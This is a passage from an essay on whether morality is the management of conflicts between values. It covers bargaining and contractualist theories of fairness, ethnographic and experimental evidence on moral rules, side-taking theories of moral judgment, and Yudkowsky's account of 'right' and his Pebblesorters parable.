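The side with the stronger threat therefore gets better terms, as does the side that is less desperate. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, discusses a well-known example in which someone offers Rich and Poor $1,000 if they can agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Poor needs the money and accepts. The $100 might even satisfy Poor as much as $900 satisfies Rich, but Luban expects most people to find the agreement outrageous. He asks how to judge agreements that end a conflict in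 a morally disturbing way, and admits that he has no answer.

The strong thesis is no answer to him either, since even $100 gives some weight to what Poor wants. A conflict account needs a fuller explanation of what makes an agreement fair if it is to provide an objection to what Rich did.

### Rawls's complaint about threats

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls uses Braithwaite's musicians to argue that bargaining is the wrong place to look for fairness. Matthew does better only because he minds noise less than silence. If their preferences were reversed, Luke would have the advantage. Rawls then imagines Matthew as a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. By Braithwaite's method, it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he liked.

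Rawls's definition of a conception of right is close to a conflict account. It is a set of general principles that people publicly recognise as the final authority for ranking their conflicting claims. The ranking must depend on relevant facts about people, not on their power to intimidate one another, which rules out trial by combat even though it also ranks claims. Rawls denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all, because people accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning.

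Rawls applied this to inherited advantages as well as threats. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls requires a fair agreement to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including those from wealth, political power and native talent. On this view, the shepherd may not use her brother's club to get more of the well, and it is doubtful that she may use a stream she inherited for this either.

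A defender of bargaining can reply that powerful people will not keep an agreement that gives them less than they could get without it. This is a serious point about which agreements will last, but the gardener was asking for a reason to think the terms are fair, and his inability to get better ones is not such a reason.

### Gauthier's limit on fallbacks

A *contractarian* account derives moral rules from what self-interested parties would agree to. Gauthier's version limits the threats they can use in bargaining, because he held that nobody may improve their own position by making someone else's worse. A party's fallback is therefore what they could have had without taking advantage of anyone. For example, a shepherd's fallback can include the use of her own stream, but not anything she could gain by having her brother threaten people with his club.

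Gauthier illustrates this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a lot on whips and guards, so one of them suggests a bargain in which they free the slaves, who go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides gain relative to where they started. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because they accepted those terms only because of it.

The story explains why masters who depend on voluntary service should not count on such a bargain. It gives a master less reason for restraint if he can guard his slaves cheaply and never needs their goodwill. If Gauthier's limit applies to him too, it looks like a moral principle that existed before the bargaining. The limit also does not help Poor if Rich got his money honestly.

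According to *Someone Else's Shoes* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Brian Barry argued that any theory deriving justice from mutual advantage can accept that an unequal start leads to an unequal finish, or settle for maximising average satisfaction. He thought it could deliver justice only by putting justice in at the beginning.

### Agreement among equals

*Contractualist* accounts put it in openly. They derive moral rules from what parties could justify to one another as equals.

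Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, wealth or idea of a good life. Nobody can hold out for terms that suit him, because he does not know which terms those are. Since everyone reasons from the same information, there is no bargaining in the usual sense, and Rawls says we can treat the choice as one made by a single person picked at random.

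Suppose a person dividing the well's water had an equal chance of turning out to be the shepherd or the gardener. If she wanted the highest average utility, she would maximise *x* + √(1 − *x*), which gives the shepherd 75% of the water. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind a veil would choose this way. This method requires a common unit of utility. It is worse for the gardener than Nash's original division, but the shepherd could not use threats to make it even worse.

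Rawls thought they would choose differently. He measured people's positions by goods such as opportunities and income rather than by utility, and allowed inequalities only if they made the worst-off as well off as possible. If we treat water as such a good, the neighbours should have half each unless an unequal division would benefit even the neighbour with the smaller share. Barry agreed with Harsanyi that people who only wanted to do well for themselves would maximise the average, and concluded that anyone who chooses Rawls's principles must already care about justice.

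T. M. Scanlon's approach has no veil, so the shepherd and the gardener know who they are. It starts from a desire to justify one's actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject, provided they also want to find principles that everyone can accept. The gardener can reject a principle that lets people take water by force, because it leaves him at the mercy of anyone stronger. It is less clear whether the shepherd could reject equal shares because half her flock would die. Scanlon's approach identifies which reasons they should exchange, but not what percentage of the water each should get, and a great deal depends on what counts as "reasonable".

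The London Review discusses Barry's book alongside one by Stuart Hampshire, who thought it was a mistake even to hope for reasoned consensus, because conflict between moral outlooks is the normal human condition. He asked only that people who have to live together negotiate when their ends clash. This conflict account requires so little that Rich could satisfy it by making Poor an offer.

### Is equality a fixed value?

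All these accounts assume some kind of equality. Nash assumes the least, that two parties with the same utilities, fallbacks and options should do equally well. This does not protect anyone who starts with less. Gauthier adds that nobody may profit by making others worse off. Rawls treats the parties as free and equal persons regardless of their power, and Scanlon assumes that each is owed a justification.

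Equality might emerge without anyone assuming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which pairs of agents repeatedly divide a good. Each agent always claims a third, a half or two-thirds of it. If the two claims total more than the whole, both agents get nothing. Strategies that do well become more common over time. Agents who claim two-thirds succeed only against those who claim a third, so the population usually ends up claiming half. In one version, where agents are somewhat more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy, every simulated population in the encyclopedia ends up claiming half.

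The simulations help explain why equal division seems natural to so many people. But Skyrms gives all the agents the same needs and the same fallback, so they start with equal power, unlike Rich and Poor.

So the equality in Rawls and Scanlon does seem to be a fixed value. It is stronger than the minimal value that conflict accounts already needed, that what each party cares about should count for *something*. It concerns how to treat people who want different things, not what they should want, so a contractualist can still define morality by the task of managing their conflicts. But he can't claim that we can work out how to manage them from the task alone. A contractarian can come closer to claiming this, but only by accepting many of the terms that more powerful parties impose.

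### Trade between people with different moral views

The parties to a conflict can also disagree about morality itself. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *moral trade* for exchanges made possible by differences in people's moral views. After such an exchange, each party thinks that the world is better than before, or that people are meeting their obligations better.

Suppose one donor plans to give $100 to a campaign to ban hunting, and another plans to give $100 to the campaign against the ban. Each counts a dollar for their own side as worth 1 and a dollar for the other side as −1, so by either donor's standards the gifts would add up to 0. Both think a dollar for the local children's hospital is worth 0.6. While still disagreeing about hunting, they can agree to send their money to the hospital instead. It then receives $200, which each donor counts as 120.

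Each has to trust the other to pay, and to have really intended to support the rival campaign. Otherwise people could take up causes they care nothing about in order to be bought off, which would be another way to profit from threats. Moral trade also suits some moral views better than others. A person who aims at better outcomes can accept a small evil to prevent a larger one, but someone who thinks she must never lie may refuse to do so even if her lie would persuade two other people to be honest. Agreements that compromise the parties' moral principles are among those Luban finds hard to assess.

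Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) considers treating a compromise between everybody's moral views as a new objective morality. It describes this as an attractive way to encourage cooperation, but notes that each view would count roughly in proportion to its holders' bargaining power, so the weak and the voiceless would do badly. If a vegetarian donates to famine relief in return for a neighbour's giving up meat, some animals benefit, but only because a human being used her bargaining power for them. The essay accepts that a compromise weighted by power may be the best result anyone can hope for, but declines to call it right.

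### Those with nothing to bargain with

The worked example becomes uncomfortable when the shepherd can take much of what she wants without the gardener's consent. If her fallback is *a* and his is 0, Nash's rule gives her a share of (2 + *a*)/3 and him (1 − *a*)/3. As she becomes better able to act without his consent, *a* approaches 1 and his share approaches 0. When *a* reaches 1, she has no reason to negotiate with him.

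In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. Rough equality of power is therefore one of his circumstances of justice. Humans could be in the creatures' position if they ever had to bargain with far more capable AI systems.

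Hume compared rational creatures too weak to resist us to animals. He also remarked that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position towards those peoples, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His remark shows how convenient it is for the strong to argue that they owe no justice to the weak, since the strong usually judge who is too weak to be owed it.

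The objection that contractarian accounts exclude the weak is old. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes justice as a pact among people who would like to wrong others without being punished but cannot, and who fear being wronged more than they would enjoy wronging others. Anyone strong enough to be safe has no reason to join. In a text hosted by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), Martha Nussbaum complains that the expectation of gaining from cooperation has enormously influenced public debate. She would start instead from an older idea of human fellowship that she finds in Hugo Grotius and other natural law writers.

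Infants cannot bargain, but most will grow up and may remember how people treated them. This may give a self-interested adult a reason to care for them, but the reason does not apply to a baby who will die before the age of five. Animals can kick or run away, but they cannot offer to stop in exchange for better treatment.

Future people are in the weakest bargaining position. If a village drains its well for good, those born there a century later can do nothing to the people who drained it. Even Rawls's veil of ignorance does not protect them by itself. The people behind it do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they are all contemporaries and that nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved for them. They could therefore agree that nobody has a duty to save for posterity. To prevent any generation from writing principles in its own favour, Rawls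 had to change his assumptions about what the parties want and add a constraint.

Self-interest can support rules that protect the helpless if other people enforce them. If a village shunned anyone who let an abandoned baby go thirsty, even the most selfish villager would have a reason to give the baby water. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, notes that punishment can make almost any norm stable. The village could instead shun anyone who gave water to abandoned babies, so enforcement makes protection possible but gives the villagers no reason to choose it over neglect.

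### Trustees, impartial choice and sympathy

A society can include the helpless by appointing trustees to speak for them. Suppose the village chooses a woman to represent its infants whenever it makes rules about the well. She can say how much water they need. But if she refuses to sign and the others can carry on without her, they lose nothing, and the infants still get nothing under Nash's rule. The village could make her a real bargaining party by giving her a veto, but it would do so only if enough of its members already thought the infants should count.

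A trustee makes more sense in a contractualist account than in a bargaining one, because the others have to justify their rules to her even if she can't threaten them. Scanlon considers trustees of this kind for animals. This is still a conflict account, since a trustee for sheep, for example, weighs what they want against what the shepherd wants and looks for a rule that takes both seriously. A trustee for future people has a harder task because nobody knows their values, though she can safely assume that they will want water.

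Impartial choice could also cover more beings if the veil of ignorance were thicker. Rawls limits his principles to persons who can understand and use them, which leaves out sheep and some human beings. We could instead imagine choosing without knowing whether we would be a shepherd, a baby or a sheep. Critics may say that it makes no sense to imagine oneself as a sheep, or that somebody has to decide who is behind the veil before anyone can choose.

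Conflict accounts have a fairly natural answer to the second complaint. Sheep and babies, unlike rivers, care about things, so they have values, and these can conflict with ours even if they can't do anything about it. Only accounts that require every party to offer something exclude the helpless for being unable to bargain. Defining morality as the management of conflicts does not require this, although people may still refuse to recognise some of the parties, as many of John Woolman's contemporaries did.

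Hume's solution was to treat sympathy as a separate source of duty. Gauthier also accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, so any duties towards them must rest on something else. Separating these duties keeps the bargaining theory simple. But a duty of kindness that comes from compassion, and would hold even towards those whom no agreement could ever include, belongs to a fixed-value account. The combined theory therefore treats only justice, or Mackie's narrow morality, as the management of conflicts between values.

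That is a large concession, because most people would count cruelty to a baby among the clearest examples of a moral wrong. If a theory defines morality by bargaining and can't explain this wrong without looking elsewhere, it has left out one of the things it most needed to explain. Sympathy is also a poor substitute for a claim. If a master took food from one of Hume's creatures, it could call him cruel, but on Hume's account it could not say that he had taken what belonged to it.

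## Evidence from human societies

Whether people's actual moralities help manage conflicts is a factual question about morality in the descriptive sense. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed two different answers. Oliver Scott Curry thinks moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation, some of which are conflicts. Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think moral judgment evolved to help people choose sides in other people's conflicts. If DeScioli and Kurzban are right, morality is closely tied to conflict but may not help the people who are quarrelling.

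### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, in *Morality as Cooperation*, uses the theory of games in which both sides can win to sort out the problems that people face when they live together. He predicts that people will everywhere approve of the behaviour that solves these problems. So far he has described seven kinds:

| Kind of cooperation | Problem behind it | What people should think good |
|---|---|---|
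| Helping kin | Relatives share genes | Caring for children, helping family, avoiding incest |
| Helping one's group | Everyone gains by acting together but has to settle on how | Loyalty, friendship, following local customs |
| Reciprocity | A cheat can take the benefit without paying the cost | Returning favours, gratitude, revenge |
| Bravery | Rivals can show their strength instead of fighting to the end | Courage, endurance, skill |
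| Deference | The weaker rival can yield before anyone gets hurt | Respect, obedience, humility |
| Division | Rivals want something they could share | Compromise, taking turns, equal shares |
| Prior possession | Rivals want something that one of them already has | Not stealing, not trespassing |

Helping kin depends on genetics more than on strategy. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

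> r × b > c

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely they are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings. If a meal is worth 2 to a woman and 5 to her hungry brother, giving it to him pays in evolutionary terms, because half of 5 is more than 2.

Bravery, deference, division and respect for possession deal with conflicts over things that more than one party wants. Curry counts them as cooperation because rivals who compete without injuring each other can both be better off. Suppose two equally strong herdsmen want the same pasture, which is worth 10 to each. Losing a fight over it is worth −30, so each can expect (10 − 30)/2 = −10 from fighting, whereas if both give way, they share the pasture.

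| | Second herdsman fights | Second herdsman gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First herdsman fights** | −10, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **First herdsman gives way** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

Without a rule, the herdsmen tend towards fighting about a third of the time and average 3.3 each. If they all follow the rule that whoever arrives first defends the pasture and whoever arrives second leaves, neither gains by breaking it, because a latecomer who fights can expect −10 instead of 0, and a man who arrived first but doesn't defend the pasture gets 5 instead of 10. If each man arrives first half the time, they average 5 and nobody gets hurt.

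A rule that the stronger man keeps the pasture would also prevent injuries, and Curry counts it as cooperation. When rivals divide something, he expects their shares to reflect their bargaining power, and to be equal only if they are equally powerful. His theory therefore treats some arrangements as moral that Rawls refused to call just. These arrangements also fit the strong thesis badly, because a weak herdsman under such a rule gets nothing beyond avoiding injury.

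In another way, Curry's theory is broader than a conflict account, because it covers cooperation that may involve no conflict, such as parents feeding their children or villagers agreeing on a market day.

### A search through sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by searching the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions. Earlier researchers had chosen these societies to be as independent of one another as possible. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed there for more than a year.

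The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs that archivists had indexed under ethics or norms, or that turned up in a keyword search. Two researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had thought relevant, and the three then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

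This produced 962 observations from 761 paragraphs. In 961 of them, people considered the cooperative behaviour good.

| Behaviour | Times described as good | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

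The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer found that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anybody. Curry and colleagues interpret this as respect for a show of dominance outweighing respect for property. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respecting property as good.

The four kinds of behaviour that deal with conflict account for nearly half of the observations. But dividing a disputed resource, as the neighbours at the well were trying to do, is by far the rarest of the seven, partly because the definition was strict. The third reader at first counted ordinary sharing and found fair division in 170 paragraphs, while the other two found it in 59. The final count was 17. The gaps in the table are also partly due to gaps in the archive, since the researchers tended to find more of the seven behaviours in societies that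 ethnographers had written more about.

### What the search could not find

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects, in a comment published with the study, that even if every cooperative act is morally good, morality may not be only about cooperation. The readers were looking for seven kinds of behaviour, so a paragraph about a ban on masturbation or a duty to one's ancestors would have counted neither for the theory nor against it. Of the 3,460 paragraphs, 2,699 (78%) produced no observation. Many of these may not describe a moral rule, but Curry and colleagues say they came across rules about laziness, honesty, chastity, gossip, purity and the behaviour expected by gods and spirits, and they leave open whether the theory can explain them.

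The coding also made a positive result likely. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and an ethnographer would rarely use those words for something a society condemned. Curry and colleagues also accept that people will condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. This exception is reasonable, but with some ingenuity it could be used to explain away almost any counterexample.

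The study's most important omission, for a conflict account, is that it did not record whose claims the rules protected. The researchers noticed that societies differed a good deal over who could own what, and that some people owned other people. A rule against stealing another man's slave would count as respect for property, although it gives no weight to what the slave wants.

They also did not measure how societies rank the seven values. They had the impression that some societies put family above the group while others put the group above family, and that some insisted on revenge where others gave it up for solidarity. Wong, in another comment, gives an example from within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Two codes can therefore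 approve of the same seven values and still settle a conflict between them in opposite ways.

According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief and cooperation in 15 cultures, research based on coded ethnographies is limited by gaps in the records and unrepresentative samples of societies.

### Larger and newer studies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and used a computer to count how often these words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They estimate that six of the seven values appear in roughly three-quarters of the societies or more, and fairness in about half.

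The estimates are probably too high. In a comparison with the earlier hand coding, the program identified 579 paragraphs as about family values, but the human readers had agreed on only 110 of these. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15%. The program's word list for family values includes "clan" and "nanna", so it can count a paragraph as about family values just because the paragraph mentions a grandmother.

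The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more interesting. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Some Pashtun in Asia encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues think such cases mostly involve competition between the seven values. This fits the daring thefts, which people admired for their courage, but it is less clear what competes with bravery among the !Kung. The Bedouin example also suggests that a rule about property may protect only some people's property.

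Experiments, unlike archives, can test whether moral rules affect what people do. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player game played for real rewards by 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds chose to cooperate. Norms about what one ought to do significantly influenced the choice, as did people's preferences and their beliefs about cooperation. The size of these effects varied between countries.

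However, people's stated morals can be only weakly related to their conduct. *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior* examined the moral ideas of over 600 people at eight sites, including foragers, herders and people who relied entirely on the market. The participants then played a game in which they could break the rules to favour someone. Those whose idea of morality included honesty were only slightly more likely to play fair, and religious beliefs predicted fair play better.

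### Choosing sides

Many animals care for their young, cooperate in groups and respect one another's territory, but apparently none of them condemn strangers for failing to do so. In *Mysteries of Morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) criticised evolutionary theories for concentrating on conscience, which restrains a person's own conduct, and neglecting condemnation. They suggested that conscience might partly be a defence that helps people avoid acts others would punish, which leaves open the question of why others would punish them.

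DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, looked for the answer in the position of bystanders. If the shepherd and the gardener come to blows in a village of twenty other people and both call for help, anyone who joins one side will offend the other. The fight will be long and many villagers will get hurt if they split ten against ten, but it will end soon if nearly all of them back the same person, because the other will have to give up. So each villager wants above all to be on the same side as everybody else.

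The villagers could always back the stronger party. Everyone knows who that is, so they would all take the same side. But if the shepherd can count on their support because she has a strong brother, she can take whatever she likes, and next time she may take from one of them.

Villagers could instead back their friends in a dispute. This keeps the powerful in check, but it divides the village and gives each side a reason to recruit more allies as the other does. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) compares this to an arms race and cites ethnographic reports of trivial squabbles that grew into brawls among hundreds of people.

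Alternatively, the villagers could judge what the two parties did. If they agree that taking water at night is wrong, they can all side against whoever took it. That may be the shepherd this week and the gardener next week, so the support each receives depends on how they behave.

A rule has to be shared to work this way, but it need not be good. A rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share might put opposite sides in the wrong in the same quarrel over water, and either would spare the villagers a fight. The rule that kept the lower caste from the well until dark could also prevent a fight, as long as nearly everyone who might join in accepted the rule. So if DeScioli and Kurzban are right, moral judgment manages conflicts for the benefit of the bystanders, and it may give the loser's values no weight.

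### Acts and outcomes

The main evidence for the theory is that people often judge acts rather than their results. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If moral judgment had evolved to produce the best results for everyone, we would expect people to approve. But bystanders who need a shared signal may find it easier to agree that someone pushed a man off a bridge than to agree on who would otherwise have died.

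Kurzban, DeScioli and a colleague tested whether a rule against killing is just a crude shortcut for kindness. They asked some people about killing a brother to save five brothers, and others about killing a stranger to save five strangers. People were more willing to kill the brother, as one would expect if they cared more about saving brothers, but they judged the two acts equally wrong, so their sense of wrongness did not follow their kindness.

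DeScioli also points to harmful rules and to people's habit of favouring whichever rule suits them. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe in their comment on the study of 60 societies, one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. DeScioli holds that people argue over moral rules because the rules will determine who wins later disputes.

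*Standing on principle* (2026) tested a further implication of the theory in seven experiments. Participants read about someone whose friend was in conflict with an acquaintance. Participants excused the person for siding against the friend if the friend had violated the person's own moral principles, but not if the person had some other motive, even an altruistic one. This fits the idea that moral judgment lets people desert their friends without losing their reputation for loyalty. But other people's moral judgments did not work as an excuse, which is a little surprising if the purpose of moral judgment is to end up on the same side as everyone else.

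The evidence about acts is weaker evidence against Curry's theory than DeScioli thinks. Curry and colleagues reply that strategies for cooperation are usually simple rules, since nobody can work out all the consequences every time. In the agreement at the well, for example, the neighbours can easily check that each takes fifty buckets, and the gardener would hardly trust a shepherd who took more whenever she thought it was for the best. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* draws on a related theory, that people prefer partners who respect rights and obligations because such partners seem more reliable in the long run. Someone who would push a companion off a bridge to save five strangers might be admirable in some ways, but few people would want him as a partner.

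DeScioli and Kurzban have more trouble explaining the content of moral rules. If any shared rule would do, we would expect at least a few societies to condemn returning favours or helping one's family. Even allowing for the faults of the coding, a score of 961 to 1 is difficult to explain with their theory. DeScioli accepts that theories of cooperation explain why people trade favours and respect property, and denies only that they explain why people judge others for not doing so. The two theories may therefore be compatible. Bystanders' need to agree could explain why people condemn at all, while the benefits of cooperation could explain which rules have lasted.

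### Taking sides to win allies

Critics of the side-taking theory ask why bystanders would use the parties' actions to choose a side. A coin toss would coordinate them just as well, and the whole village could watch it, whereas few people see a theft. The theory also doesn't explain what bystanders gain by taking a side when they could stay out of the conflict.

A rival theory is that people take sides to win allies. Someone who has just been robbed needs help and will value it highly. If he is normally capable and well liked, he will also be able to return the favour, so he is worth helping. A man who keeps injuring people makes a poor ally, because his friends will constantly have to defend him. Bystanders therefore have a reason to notice which acts leave others in need, and to be more upset by the theft of a car than of five dollars.

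This theory explains some things that the side-taking theory does not, such as why people judge a lie told for someone else's benefit less severely than a selfish one, although both are lies and would give bystanders the same signal. It also explains why the first examples of wrongdoing that come to mind nearly always involve harm. But it has some difficulty explaining impartiality, since people looking for allies have no obvious reason to judge friends and strangers alike. Its supporters answer that people need an unbiased idea of which acts cause trouble in order to predict whom others will turn against, even if they mean to use it for their own advantage.

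If this theory is right, morality manages conflicts only as a side effect. A bystander who helps the victim of a theft may end the dispute, or may make it worse by drawing in the thief's friends.

### Wrongs without victims

All three theories have to explain why people condemn acts that seem to harm nobody, like eating the dead dog in Haidt's story. Bloom thinks sexual morality refutes any account based on cooperation. He says that when people are outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig, it is hardly because the man is a bad cooperator. He also doubts that any culture is entirely indifferent to what people do with the corpse of someone they loved.

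Curry and colleagues answer that many rules about sex concern cooperation. Adultery breaks an agreement between spouses, incest harms close relatives, and taking someone else's partner resembles theft. Careless disposal of corpses can spread disease. Smith and Kurzban bring up the Indian prohibition on killing cows, but many Hindus regard the cow as a mother, so killing one may seem like betraying the family.

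Some of these explanations are plausible, especially the one about adultery, but others are strained. Curry and colleagues suggest that people despise masturbation and bestiality in men because these acts indicate that a man can't attract a mate. But being unable to attract a mate is not uncooperative, and most people don't consider it immoral. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, one can connect nearly any rule to cooperation after the fact. The theory is easier to test where it makes a prediction in advance. For instance, it predicts that people will moralise disgust only when it helps to solve some problem of cooperation, and will not think it immoral to eat rotten food.

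Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard offer a different reply. They propose that people condemn drunkenness, gluttony, lust and idleness, even if these are not uncooperative in themselves, because they believe that indulgence weakens self-control and that people with little self-control are more likely to cheat. If the shepherd drinks every evening, the gardener may worry that she will cheat at the well at midnight. A rule against drinking would then protect their agreement indirectly, as would fasts and other exercises in restraint.

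This explains puritanical rules well, even if people are wrong to think that indulgence weakens self-control. It works less well for the dead dog or for cleaning a toilet with the national flag, because neither is much of a temptation. Wong adds that some moral ideals are partly about beauty. Confucians admire a person who performs the rituals of greeting and mourning gracefully, and he doubts that a concern for making cooperation work fully explains this admiration.

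Some victimless wrongs therefore probably have nothing to do with conflict, even indirectly. This does not refute the strong thesis, which is about whole codes, but it suggests that large parts of some codes are unrelated to managing conflict, the task that is supposed to define them.

### When morality causes conflict

Moral judgment may also make conflicts worse. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term *moral conviction* for the belief that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than just preference or custom. She and her colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed about such an issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. This is discouraging for Stuart Hampshire's hope that people with opposed moral outlooks can at least negotiate. DeScioli cites surveys by T. J. Ryan that link moral conviction to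 political extremism and hostility.

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue that most people who commit violence believe it is right, and often that it is their duty. Someone who kills to avenge a brother, for example, may have to overcome fear and pity to do it.

Curry's data support this, because some of the observations in favour of "cooperation" are of rules that tell people to fight. The readers counted avenging a relative's death as helping one's family, seeking revenge for an injury as reciprocity, and going to war for one's group as group loyalty. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate and that 38 considered it a moral duty.

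Such rules could still have begun as ways of managing conflict. Suppose each neighbour at the well does whatever the other did last time. The threat of retaliation stops both from taking too much, until one does so by mistake. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and the policy that prevented conflict can now prolong it indefinitely. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of feuds in Montenegro in which the rest of the tribe badly wanted peace but also deeply respected a clan that insisted on evening the score.

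Group loyalty does similar harm to outsiders. Like the honour code of the feuding families, it can keep the peace within each group while making conflict between groups more violent.

### The weak and the strong thesis

This evidence supports the weak thesis, that managing conflicts is one of the things morality does. Respect for property appears in 54 of the 60 societies, and it is hard to see what such a rule does if it does not reduce fighting over possessions. Moral conviction and feuds are evidence that morality also does other things, some of them harmful, but this is consistent with the weak thesis.

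The strong thesis is harder to test because a definition of morality determines what researchers count as morality. If anthropologists discovered a people whose rules were all about purity, a defender of the thesis could say that the people had taboos but no morality. *Questioning origins* raises a related problem for theories that trace morality to emotions. Someone has to decide which emotions are moral, and that decision already involves ethical assumptions.

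The sixty societies include no such people, since the readers found at least one of the seven kinds of cooperation in each. But even if every society had rules for managing conflicts, that would not show that managing them is what morality is for. Every heart makes a thumping sound, though that is not its function. Societies may all have such rules because none could last without them, whatever else their moralities are about.

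So the strong thesis still depends on why moral rules lasted. If Curry is right, most of them lasted because they benefited the people who followed them, although some of those people benefited very little. If DeScioli and Kurzban are right, the rules lasted because they helped bystanders avoid a fight. The strong thesis would then be right that morality manages conflicts but wrong that it has to give some weight to each party's values, unless its defenders are willing to say that much of what people have always called morality is not morality.

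## Fixed values, and whether an alien code would be a morality

Most people think slavery was wrong because of what it did to the slaves, not because it managed conflicts badly. They think it would have been just as wrong if no slave had ever rebelled.

The main attraction of fixed-value accounts is that they find the wrong in what happens to the victim, so they need no trustees for babies and no second self for the castaway. They also give grounds for condemning some ways of ending a conflict that are hard to condemn on a conflict account. Suppose the upper caste in the village drugs the lower caste's children from birth, so that they grow up wanting only to serve. Nobody's values conflict any more. Someone who holds a conflict account could object to drugging adults, because that would override values they already have, but a newborn has no values about how to live. A believer in fixed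 values can say that the upper caste has wronged these children, whatever they now want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, challenges people who say they know nothing about what morality contains. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he asks how they know it isn't simply "do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who rejects that answer must already know something about the content of morality. He also imagines that three people find a pie and one demands all of it. Politics and bargaining might settle who gets what, but he thinks the fair division is still a third each, whether or not all three accept it.

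Conflict accounts already need one fixed value, that what each party cares about should count for something. A critic can ask why there shouldn't be more, but adding more raises the question of whose values to add. Aliens are a useful test because they might share none of ours.

### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's answer starts from two ways of using a word like "sexy". We can ask whether someone is sexy *to* a particular person, in which case the answer depends on whose taste we consult. Or we can use the word for one particular taste, and then the only thing left to specify is who we are judging. He uses "right" in the second way:

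> right(act), not right(person, act)

When he calls an act right, he means it does well on a long list of questions, such as whether the child lived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether there has been justice. Nobody knows the whole list or could write it out. It also includes any arguments that would change the speaker's mind if she heard them. So people can be mistaken about what is right, as the defenders of slavery were, because they have not yet heard or thought through some good arguments.

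To show that a property can depend on how a brain sorts things and still be a matter of fact, Yudkowsky imagines people who automatically see the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. To them, seventeen apples would resemble two apples, since both numbers leave a remainder of 2. The apples aren't labelled with a 2, and other creatures might never notice the resemblance, but anyone who said the remainder was 3 would be wrong.

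Yudkowsky concludes that if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. He might do it, but none of the questions on the list is about what he would want after taking the pill.

### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, is a parable about a species that lives only to sort pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, but the reader may notice that correct heaps always contain a prime number of pebbles. A leader called Biko declared that 91 was correct, and his followers made many heaps of that size. Later generations sensed that something was wrong with 91, which is 7 × 13, and scattered the heaps. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of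 19, the two factors of 1,957.

The Pebblesorters therefore have errors, reformers and something like progress. They also have Heap Relativists, who think that opinions about heaps merely drift from one age to the next. Their history looks much like the history of human arguments about justice.

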